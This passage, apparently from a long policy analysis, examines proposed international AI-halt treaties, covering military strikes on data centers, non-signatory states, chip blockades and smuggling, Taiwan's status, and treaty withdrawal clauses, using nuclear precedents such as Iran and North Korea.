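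Israel attacked on 13 June. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold two days later. The fighting killed about 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. Israel had prepared the operation for months, so the vote probably did not cause it. The vote also did not make the attack legal, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't authorise force and Israel has never joined it. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel.

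The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. In July the Pentagon estimated that they had delayed the program by one to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment had put the delay at only a few months. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. After the strikes, inspectors could no longer verify where this uranium was, and on 2 July Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

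An attack on a data center would probably have a similar result. It could destroy the chips but not copies of the model's weights, which are much easier to hide than uranium. The target would also have little reason to readmit inspectors, whose verification is supposed to end the attack under Article XII. A treaty could partly solve this problem by requiring the attacker to pause strikes whenever the target admits inspectors.

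On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the American operation was plainly illegal, because the Security Council had not authorised it and Iran had not carried out an armed attack that would justify self-defence. An attacker that claimed Article XII's protection for a similar campaign would have to show that killing a head of state was not an attempt at regime change. Under the coalition agreement, the United States could veto a ruling on this.

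Two rounds of strikes within nine months also suggest that force may have to be repeated. A government that expects this has good reason to hide its next project better. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was poorly suited to making a bomb, Iraq greatly expanded a secret weapons program that inspectors missed before the 1991 Gulf War. An airstrike on a declared data center could similarly push a government from a monitored program into a hidden one.

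### Stating the threat openly

MIRI accepts that a treaty could leave force unmentioned, as most arms-control agreements do, but gives two reasons for including it. The treaty depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows what will happen to a violator. Written rules can also limit when and how states may attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such rules, but countries have still bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran.

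The second reason is stronger, but only if somebody can enforce the limits. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, it had no treaty clause to cite, and the Security Council condemned the attack. Under Article XII, an attacker could claim in advance that the target's own signature had made the attack lawful. A majority could reject that claim afterwards under the book treaty, but the coalition agreement would give its two most powerful members the same permission without an effective limit, because they could veto the review of Protective Actions. That agreement would probably be safer if it left out force between the United States and China, or if their vetoes did not apply to the review.

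The other proposals contain much less about force. The Miotti-Wasil treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 proposals, and TAISC as Scholefield and colleagues describe it have no equivalent of Article XII. Under the Miotti-Wasil treaty, the Security Council could still authorise military action after a report of a suspected project, unless a permanent member vetoed it. The plan for middle powers relies mainly on economic pressure. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* comes closest to the MIRI drafts, because it would give every participating country the means to halt dangerous AI development anywhere.

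A treaty that doesn't mention force leaves the UN Charter's rules as they are. Its members could still threaten a violator, but they would have to justify an attack under Article 51 or win a vote in the Security Council.

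## States that never sign and the data centers on their soil

A treaty doesn't bind a country that never agreed to it. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an outside state takes on a treaty obligation only if it expressly accepts that obligation in writing. If Malaysia never joined a halt treaty, a company there could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP without putting Malaysia in breach. A treaty rule can also bind outside states if it becomes customary law, but that requires widespread, consistent state practice, and a compute cap would start with none.

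The MIRI drafts work mainly by setting rules for how members treat outsiders. Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to artificial superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI of the draft on If Anyone Builds It applies a "presumption of denial" to any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to an outsider. The drafts encourage but don't require members to look for dangerous projects in outside countries.

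Article VI also requires members to get permission before selling outsiders non-AI chips made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which include the main processor of nearly every modern phone and laptop. These sales carry no presumption of denial, so the agency could approve them all. But a country that stayed outside would depend on foreign officials for its phones and hospital computers. The article doesn't specify whether selling a finished phone counts as selling a chip.

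### Accused without a hearing

The complaint procedure in Article XI covers only disputes between members. If Malaysia stayed outside the book treaty and a member suspected a huge training run in the Malaysian state of Johor, the member wouldn't have to notify Malaysia, and Malaysia wouldn't get the five days that members get to explain themselves. The council may ask a non-member for information but doesn't have to.

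Article XII nevertheless allows Protective Actions against non-members. A non-member hasn't consented to them, so the attacker would have to justify them as self-defence. The council would review an attack on a data center in Johor afterwards, but Malaysia couldn't file a complaint because only members can raise the misuse of Protective Actions.

The wording of Article XII is also flawed, because it permits action against outsiders whose activities are "in violation of" the treaty, and a state can't violate a treaty it never joined. The phrase is presumably meant to cover activities that would violate the treaty if a member carried them out. The presumption of intent is also harsher on an outsider than on a member, because an outsider can't apply for authorisation or an exemption.

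Negotiators could fix this without Malaysia's signature. Article 36 of the Vienna Convention lets a treaty give rights to outside states and presumes that they accept. Article 32 of the UN Charter similarly requires the Security Council to invite a state outside the UN to join the discussion of any dispute it is involved in. An AI treaty could give an accused outsider the same 36 hours and five days as a member, plus the chance to invite inspectors. Ignoring the offer would strengthen the case against the outsider.

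### How tight would a chip blockade have to be?

In its post on countries that stay outside a treaty, MIRI argues that most of the threats they pose disappear if they don't have AI chips. A handful of companies control each step of chip production, so MIRI concludes that no other country could make state-of-the-art AI chips if China, the United States and their close allies all joined the treaty.

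That conclusion looks sound, but it depends heavily on China. Huawei designs its own AI chips, though China's chipmaking has relied on foreign parts, including processors that TSMC made for an intermediary until it cut that company off in 2024. China may not rely on them for much longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, a type that only ASML sells, although it had not yet produced working chips. A coalition without China could slow Chinese chipmaking but not stop it.

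Chips that outsiders already own are a bigger problem than new production. At half of an H100's top speed, c chips reach the training cap in

23,400 / c days.

To make a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP take more than a year, members would have to limit an outsider to 64 H100s. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be about 6,400. An outsider with 0.1% of the world's frontier AI chips would have about 20,000. If each was as fast as an H100, the outsider could reach the cap in 28 hours.

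MIRI expects chips in countries that don't sign to wear out and become obsolete, but this would take a long time. If 10% of them failed each year, a country with 100,000 H100s would still have 59,000 after five years, enough to reach the treaty's training cap in under ten hours. Obsolescence might hardly help, because the treaty bans research into better AI chips, so a five-year-old chip would still be close to the best anyone could buy.

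Smuggling would add to the stock of chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in breach of the rules on China. At MIRI's 2025 price, that would buy about 5,100 H100s, which could reach the cap in under five days but would take 15 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A blockade that lets through this many chips can't enforce the cap on a state outside the treaty. It could still delay the largest training runs, which matters more if danger grows with scale.

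How long the coalition's advantage in chips could hold back countries that don't sign depends on progress in algorithms. Those countries would be free to do the research that members had banned, and MIRI accepts that their progress might eventually cancel out the advantage. It thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years. That seems plausible for a country with few researchers, but much less so for one that had recruited a few hundred of the best.

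### Rewards, import bans and the ozone treaty

MIRI would rather persuade outside countries to join than blockade them. It suggests that members let newcomers use the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and that richer members give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. The bans are partly meant to protect companies inside the coalition, which might otherwise lose business to foreign rivals with no safety costs and then lobby their own governments to stay out.

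The best precedent for dealing with states that don't sign is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it met the protocol's limits. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had refused to join without such money, and every UN member state has now joined.

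Countries gained little by staying out of the Montreal Protocol because companies were already developing substitutes for the banned chemicals. An AI treaty would lack that advantage, since a government that expects ASI to make it rich or dominant might think staying out was worth any trade ban.

Import bans also work poorly against software. In 2023 a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model that anyone can download for free. A ban on Emirati AI services would take some customers away from the institute but wouldn't stop people from using a model like that.

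A wider ban might put more pressure on states that never sign. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries, not companies, as meeting safety standards. Certified countries would ban goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. A car designed with AI from an uncertified country might then be impossible to sell in most of the world.

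Customs officers can't see whether an AI helped to design a car. The Montreal Protocol's members had the same problem when they considered banning products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided that such a ban wasn't feasible. Members of an AI treaty could avoid testing each product by banning whole categories from an uncertified country, but that would punish many firms that had never used a forbidden model.

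The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, shows that certification can work without a country's consent. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, which makes banks warier of them. The United Arab Emirates went on the list in March 2022, tightened its rules and came off in February 2024. Fixing bank supervision is a much smaller concession than giving up frontier AI, but the case shows a Gulf state responding to pressure that involved no threat of force.

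### People who take their knowledge abroad

Blocking chip shipments to a country doesn't stop engineers from moving there. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium-enrichment company Urenco, went home to Pakistan with centrifuge designs. Pakistan, which has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested nuclear weapons in 1998. An AI researcher might not need to carry documents, because many useful training methods are simple enough to remember.

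According to MIRI, the ban on assisting forbidden research would apply to people and companies wherever they are, so an American who taught banned methods in a non-member country would be breaking the law. The treaty text is less clear. Article VIII forbids "parties", meaning states, to assist banned research and requires them to prevent it "within" their jurisdiction, but it doesn't require them to prosecute citizens for what they do abroad. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does require this, and it would be easy to copy.

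Prosecution would deter people who hoped to come home one day, but not those who had moved for good. MIRI also wants to pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire. It cites a center founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar program for AI developers looks affordable. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of the price of the chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Some of these staff now earn far more, so the offer wouldn't persuade everyone.

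### Who controls a data center abroad?

What members can do without force depends on who owns the chips and where they are.

| Situation | Who has jurisdiction | What members could do without force |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's company owns the chips at home | The outsider | Refuse new chips, parts and repairs; offer inspections or buy the chips |
| A member's company runs a data center in an outside country | The outsider over the site, the member over the company | Order the company to stop work or remove the chips |
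| An outsider rents chips inside a member country | The member where the chips are | Inspect the work, stop the run or close the account |
| Taiwan | Taiwan's government in practice, though China claims the island | Arrange inspections without treating Taiwan as a state |

Humain, a company backed by the Saudi state, is an example of an outsider that could own its chips. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to Humain and the same number to G42, an Emirati company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is at least twice as fast as an H100, so 35,000 of them could reach the training cap in about eight hours. If Saudi Arabia didn't join the treaty, the United States could refuse further chip sales and repairs, but it would have no authority over a data center in Riyadh.

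Conditions on chip sales work best when the supplier imposes them before delivery. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments to keep its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A supplier could similarly refuse to ship chips unless the buyer's government accepted inspectors at the site, even if that government never joined the treaty.

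G42 is building a data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, so control of the site is divided. The companies announced the project in May 2025 and plan a capacity of one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Even that first stage could hold around 200,000 H100s, enough to reach the cap in three hours. If the United States joined a treaty and the Emirates didn't, the US government could order both American companies to stop an illegal run. Article IV would require it to do so if the companies' work abroad fell "within its jurisdiction".

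A member's duty to control its companies might not extend to their subsidiaries incorporated in states that never sign. In 1970 the International Court of Justice held in the *Barcelona Traction* case that a company generally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. A company incorporated in the United Arab Emirates would then be Emirati even if Americans owned all of it, and the American government could argue that it had no duty to control the company. Article IV should cover entities under a member's "jurisdiction or control", including foreign subsidiaries.

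The host could also keep the chips. When European sanctions required leasing companies to take back their aircraft from Russia in 2022, Russia let its airlines re-register the planes, and about 400 stayed. The airlines kept many flying without official spare parts. A government in the Gulf could seize a data center in the same way, although running it without the operators' engineers and software would be harder. Members should therefore bring chips home, or disable them, before a dispute turns hostile. Article VI already makes it difficult to send more, because it sets a presumption of denial for any transfer to an entity outside the member states, even if an American company is sending chips to its own building.

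Companies in member states can also rent chips in states that haven't signed. In March 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. If each server held eight H100s, the 300 servers could reach the cap in ten days. If China had joined the treaty and Malaysia hadn't, China alone would be responsible for stopping such a run, and it would have no inspectors in the building. A rule allowing members' companies to rent large clusters only at monitored sites would close this gap.

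### Renting a member's chips

It is much safer for outsiders to rent chips in a member country than for members to rent chips in a non-member country. The drafts allow outsiders to do this because inspectors would already be monitoring the chips. For example, an Emirati hospital could run an existing model on servers in France, and the French operator could cut off the hospital's access if it tried to train a new one.

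Without a treaty, nobody has to intervene. The institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on as many as 4,096 chips that it rented from Amazon. The model has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb it took

6 × 180 × 10⁹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

nearly four times the cap in the MIRI drafts. Under either draft, inspectors at Amazon's data center would have had to stop the run, and nobody would have had to threaten Abu Dhabi.

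Scher and colleagues note that members could go further and ban outsiders from renting chips or even from using models over the internet. This exposes a conflict in MIRI's plan, which is supposed to offer access to supervised computing as a reward for joining. Outsiders who can rent the same chips have less reason to join, but a ban would give them more reason to build data centers that nobody monitors, which seems worse. A sensible compromise would let outsiders run existing models on members' chips but allow only members to train new ones.

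### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state and China would oppose its joining a treaty. Both MIRI drafts suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear weapons. Taiwan says it follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspects its reactors under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

The government in Taipei ratified the nuclear treaty in 1970, the year before it lost China's seat at the UN, so the drafters aren't quite right to describe Taiwan as never having signed it. The inspection agreement didn't stop Taiwan from pursuing a secret weapons program, which the United States forced it to close in 1988 after a Taiwanese scientist defected. The arrangement worked in the end because Taiwan depended on American protection.

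Taiwan wouldn't be a member, so Article VI, read literally, would create a presumption against supplying new ASML machines to TSMC. Treating Taiwan as a member for this purpose would solve the problem under the book treaty, but might not under the coalition agreement, which requires both the United States and China to consent to any transfer of chipmaking equipment. By refusing consent, China could slowly weaken Taiwan's main industry without leaving the agreement or breaking its rules.

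Jurisdiction over Taiwan's data centers is just as sensitive, because China might insist on registering them as its own. The coalition agreement also requires Chinese inspectors to approve larger training runs, and Taiwan would be reluctant to admit them. China might also cite Article XII to justify seizing a factory in Taiwan. The article forbids annexation, but China already regards Taiwan as its territory.

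The World Trade Organization offers a better model for including Taiwan, because it admits customs territories as well as states. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", three weeks after China. An AI treaty could similarly admit "chip-producing territories", with inspectors from countries that both China and Taiwan accepted and a guaranteed supply of equipment for as long as inspections continued. China agreed to this formula for trade when it was a much weaker country, and it might not agree to it for AI now.

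### Living with holdouts

*If Anyone Builds It* credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. An AI treaty with three determined holdouts might also reduce the number of dangerous projects, but MIRI thinks even one such project would be too many.

India shows how a blockade can weaken over time. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. From 1992 the group refused nuclear exports to countries that didn't accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 it exempted India, largely because the United States wanted India as a partner. The Emirates promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and might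 one day be exempted from a chip blockade for a similar reason.

The UN Security Council can bind states that refuse to sign a treaty. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to stop terrorists and other private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That includes India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution. A similar resolution could require every state to register its large chip clusters and stop private companies from exceeding the treaty's cap on training. Any of the five permanent members could veto it. It would also face India's complaint about Resolution 1540, that the Council was making laws for countries that had no say in them.

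Resolution 1540 doesn't restrict governments' own weapons programs, which is probably one reason it passed. The IAEA's arrangements with the three holdouts, India, Israel and Pakistan, are a more useful model for government programs. All three let the agency inspect some nuclear facilities, often because a foreign supplier insisted, but keep inspectors away from their weapons. An AI treaty could similarly let a state that hasn't joined keep its chips at any site it opens to continuous monitoring. Inspectors could then monitor the campus in Abu Dhabi even if the Emirates refused to join.

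Article I of the MIRI drafts allows only members to own such chips, so it would have to change. The change might lead some governments to stay out, since they could keep their data centers without accepting the research ban. It would still be worth making, because a non-member with 200,000 monitored chips is much less dangerous than one with 20,000 hidden chips.

### Two members or most of the world's chips

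The Miotti-Wasil treaty needs only two ratifications, so it could enter into force between, for example, Iceland and Uruguay, with every frontier developer outside it. It does not bar trade with non-members. Its ban on transfers covers oversized AI systems but not chips, so members could keep supplying chips to a country racing to build artificial superintelligence. The treaty promises to spread the benefits of safe AI "globally", which gives outsiders no extra reason to join.

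Starting a treaty with just two rivals has some advantages, since they could test the rules on each other and any state could join later. But if the two were the United States and China, each would want to know what would happen in other countries before it stopped training. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by requiring ratification from at least eleven countries that together used two-thirds of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could wait for members with, say, 95% of the world's AI computing capacity. Even then, about a million chips would be outside the treaty if the remaining 5% consisted of average chips, so it would need a plan for them from the first day.

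*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would be a non-proliferation treaty for the best AI chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives members a right to peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. The MIRI drafts offer members less, because they presume approval for chip sales between members but don't guarantee that anyone will sell.

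Under the plan for a coalition of middle powers, the first outsiders would probably be the United States and China. This reverses the usual roles, since the members would then be penalizing the two countries with the most AI computing power and the largest economies.

### Is it fair to deny chips to outsiders?

In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, called the division between countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons and the rest "nuclear apartheid". An African government with no frontier AI company could make a similar complaint about chips, since it did nothing to create the danger and the countries that did would decide whether it could build a data center.

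Members may refuse to sell chips to a country that hasn't joined, and may use sanctions to push it to join, within the limits of their trade agreements. Countries are generally free to choose their trading partners, and in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua didn't breach the customary rule against intervention. Members may not threaten to bomb the country, and a treaty obtained by threatening force in breach of the UN Charter is void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state that joined to avoid an airstrike could later claim that it had never been bound.

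The moral objection, that these states never consented to the treaty, is stronger. But if an unsupervised project in one country could kill everyone, people elsewhere haven't consented to that risk either. For someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger, this is a good reason to prevent anyone from running a large training cluster unsupervised, but a poor one for denying a country a few hundred monitored chips to run existing models or making it ask permission to import laptops.

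Negotiators could narrow the rules to match the danger. They could exempt consumer electronics and medical equipment from Article VI, let non-signatories rent chips and keep any that are monitored, and guarantee supplies to any country that accepted inspections. Poorer countries would also need help with the cost of joining, as they received under the Montreal Protocol.

Even with those changes, the coalition agreement would be hard to defend as an open invitation, because new members would have no vote. The United States and China could tighten the rules the following year, and a government that had joined to get chips would have to comply or give them up.

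## Withdrawal from the treaty

A member that expects to lose a vote on whether it violated the treaty can withdraw before the vote. If withdrawing frees it to continue the disputed activity, a finding against it would have little effect, so the terms of withdrawal matter as much as the penalties.

### The exit clauses

The MIRI drafts and the Miotti-Wasil treaty take their basic withdrawal rule from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, and no institution can reject its reasons. The United States relied on a similar clause when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

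| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give reasons? | What it must give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Yes | Nothing |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | No | Nothing |
| Miotti-Wasil treaty | 6 months | Yes | Nothing |
| Both MIRI drafts | 12 months | No | Covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

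Under the MIRI drafts, a leaving state must spend the 12-month notice period helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the agency or council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Other members may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves. MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the notice period and the duty to cooperate. The drafters acknowledge on If Anyone Builds It that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

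A state that leaves the Miotti-Wasil treaty keeps all its chips. If the United States left, OpenAI's site in Abilene could start a run of 10²⁶ FLOP the day after the six-month withdrawal period ended and finish it in 2.3 days, without breaking the treaty.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and PauseAI's proposals don't include draft articles, so negotiators would have to write the exit terms. If they wrote none, or adopted a version of TAISC without any, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. It allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires 12 months' notice. A treaty with no exit clause can therefore be harder to leave than one with a strict clause. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied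 that it couldn't leave unless every other member agreed, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the treaty.

### How North Korea left the NPT

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave, blaming an American-South Korean military exercise and the International Atomic Energy Agency's demand for a special inspection. China opposed strong measures, so the UN Security Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. According to the Acronym Institute, North Korea took back its notice on the 89th day of the three-month notice period, after the United States offered to negotiate, and later argued that it had only suspended the notice. A 1994 agreement with the United States then froze North Korea's plutonium program for nearly a decade.

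On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993 (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

Whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid depends partly on how the NPT words its notice requirement. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, says the treaty has states promise three months' notice but doesn't clearly make notice a condition of leaving. On that reading, North Korea might have left the treaty and still owe reparation to any state harmed by its short notice. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003) instead counted three months from the announcement and dated the exit to 10 April. VOA reported that when that period ended, Japan still considered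 North Korea bound because it hadn't followed the withdrawal procedure. North Korea's status was still an open issue seven years later, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010).

The Security Council at first took no action on North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, attribute this to China, which insisted on negotiations. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions, demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons.

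Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, explain that Resolution 1718 copied the NPT's obligations into an order under the UN Charter, without returning North Korea to the treaty. States can't lawfully withdraw from such an order the way they can from a treaty. North Korea disobeyed it and tested again in 2009.

MIRI cites UN Security Council Resolution 1718 as a precedent for keeping a former member subject to Protective Actions, but the precedent is weak. The Council acted collectively, under a Charter article that covers only measures short of force, whereas the MIRI drafts let any member attack alone. The resolution also came 45 months after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

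Park defends the NPT in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, arguing that its inspections exposed North Korea's violations and gave other countries a legitimate basis for responding. That is a fair defence of the inspectors, but their right to inspect depended on North Korea's membership. Its inspection agreement was to last only as long as it belonged to the NPT, so a valid withdrawal from the treaty would also end the agreement.

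The MIRI drafts repeat some of the wording that caused trouble. Under them, a state promises to give notice "12 months in advance", so it could copy North Korea and claim that its withdrawal took effect immediately. The Miotti-Wasil treaty is better drafted on this point because a withdrawal "will only take effect" six months after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. None of the three texts prevents a state from suspending its notice on the last day and reviving it years later. A state could give notice soon after joining, suspend it after 364 days and claim a permanent right to leave on one day's notice. One sentence could fix this by requiring the full notice period to start again after any suspension.

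MIRI also dropped the NPT clause's requirements to state reasons for withdrawing and to notify the Security Council, both of which are useful. American and Soviet negotiators added them in 1967. When Brazil objected that they limited the right to leave, the Soviet delegate agreed that they did, but said the Council's responsibility for peace justified the limits. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that if a withdrawal could threaten the peace, the Council may delay it, attach conditions to it or forbid it. Restoring the requirements would have few drawbacks, though they wouldn't help against a permanent member of the Council, which has a veto.

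### Disarming on the way out

MIRI's requirement that a withdrawing government give up its chips addresses the main weakness of the NPT's withdrawal clause, which let North Korea keep its reactor and plutonium. But the government would have to give up the chips just when it has decided that its supreme interests are in danger.

A government may withdraw because another party cheated. Suppose the United States discovers a secret Chinese training run and China blocks a finding of violation under the coalition agreement. If the United States then gives notice of withdrawal, it must remove or disable its own data centers while China keeps its chips and the illegal model, and no American president would comply.

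The United States would probably suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention instead of using the withdrawal clause. Article 60 lets any innocent party suspend a treaty for itself after a material breach, if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. The usual procedure takes three months, or less in cases of special urgency, and doesn't require the suspending party to surrender chips. Neither MIRI draft rules out suspension, so a government could accuse its rival of a material breach and avoid the withdrawal clause.

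Even a withdrawing state that wanted to comply would find the terms hard to meet. Inspectors are supposed to certify that the state will be "unable" to deploy systems above the treaty's thresholds. But DeepSeek-R1 is already above them, anyone can download it, and it fits on 16 H100s, which a withdrawing state is allowed to keep. The equipment rule also covers machines for making non-AI chips, so to leave, the United States would have to give up Intel's factories in Arizona and Oregon, which mainly make ordinary computer processors.

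The drafts contain no timetable for removing the chips, so a state could do nothing for eleven months and claim that it still intended to comply. If the state had to remove a twelfth of the chips each month, other members would see a refusal in the first month, while they still had time to respond.

A withdrawing state that refuses to cooperate during its notice period would commit an ordinary violation, because it is still a party to the treaty. The council could find it in breach of Article XV and call for sanctions, or order it to surrender its chips, though it would already have refused to do so. Refusal alone doesn't permit force, because Article XV isn't one of the articles whose violation allows Protective Actions.

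A country that has left the treaty faces Protective Actions only if credible evidence indicates "activities aimed at ASI development or deployment". If it kept a million chips and used them only to run existing models, the treaty would give other members no clear right to attack, even though Article I denies such chips to non-members. Inspections there would also end on a date known a year in advance. The last weeks of the notice period would be dangerous, because a frightened government might prefer to strike while it still knew where the chips were.

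### Voting on the way out

Neither MIRI draft suspends a council member's vote after it gives notice of withdrawal. This matters little in the book treaty's fifteen-member council, but under the coalition agreement the United States or China could use its last year as a member to veto any finding that it had refused to disarm.

The United States could also use this veto over where its chips went. The coalition agreement requires a leaving state to move its chips to "Executive Council-approved control", so the United States could reject every site that China proposed. It could still destroy the chips, but nobody could order it to without its agreement. The technical body would also have to keep sending the United States unfiltered data about Chinese data centers, which would be useful to a government preparing to race.

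If the United States left, China would be the only remaining founding member of the council. Scher and colleagues don't specify whether China would then govern alone. If it did, other members might reasonably leave too.

Negotiators could adapt Article 50 of the European Union's founding treaty, which excludes a departing country from the other governments' discussions and decisions about its departure. Britain kept its vote on other matters until it left in January 2020. An AI treaty would also need to limit the departing state's access to data about its rivals. Under the coalition agreement, the only other council member would be the departing state's rival, so the technical body or an outside panel would have to rule on whether the departing state had complied.

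### Violations committed before leaving

A state that trains a model in violation of a treaty and then withdraws is still responsible for the violation. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a departing state from future obligations, unless the treaty provides otherwise, but doesn't cancel the legal consequences of what it did as a member. France proposed applying this principle to the NPT in 2004, and the Security Council affirmed it in Resolution 1887, where it also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay" (UN, 2009).

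A state responsible for a violation could have to delete the model, give up the chips it had used or pay compensation, but somebody would have to order this. Article XI of the MIRI drafts covers complaints by one party against another, so nobody could use it to bring a new complaint against a former member. It is unclear whether the council could finish a case that was already open. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a state's withdrawal doesn't affect cases the court was already considering.

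The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019, while the court's prosecutor was examining killings in the country's war on drugs. In 2025, Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant because a later government cooperated. Russia, by contrast, has ignored the European Court of Human Rights since the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022, although that court still rules on Russia's earlier conduct.

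Germany proposed a stricter rule in 2004, under which a state in breach of the NPT couldn't leave at all. Bunn and Rhinelander supported it. Such a rule would keep in force the state's duty to admit inspectors and any consent it had given to Protective Actions, though it wouldn't physically keep inspectors in the country. A rival could abuse the rule by making an accusation as soon as it heard that a state wanted to leave. To limit this, the treaty could give the council 60 days after the notice to confirm a violation, and let the state leave if the council didn't confirm one. In the coalition agreement, the vetoes would make the rule useless against the United States and China.

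Resolution 1887 also encourages suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve a right to take it back if the buyer ends its inspection agreement. It urges them to require that inspections of the equipment continue in that case. Neither measure binds suppliers, but both would suit AI chips. The United States could make a Malaysian buyer agree to return its Nvidia chips if Malaysia left the treaty. The condition wouldn't depend on a council vote, but it wouldn't cover American chips in America or Huawei's chips in China.

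### Would anyone join a treaty this hard to leave?

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in 2005 that exit clauses let states make deeper commitments by insuring them against a bad bargain. The withdrawal clause in MIRI's draft treaty removes much of that insurance.

Requiring a country to give up its AI chips when it withdraws could make joining riskier than staying out. A country with 100,000 H100s, worth about $3 billion at MIRI's 2025 price, could keep them if it never joined, though it couldn't easily buy more. If it joined and later left, it would lose them all. A government that thought it had a one-in-five chance of wanting to leave would count that as an expected loss of about $600 million.

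The drafters reply that easy exit would defeat the treaty's purpose. MIRI writes that states wanting to leave pose an "outsized risk", because the coalition should include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues add that if one country left to race, others might follow. They think governments would have the political will to join if they understood the danger. They describe their clause as a minimal deterrent compared with options such as mutual kill switches.

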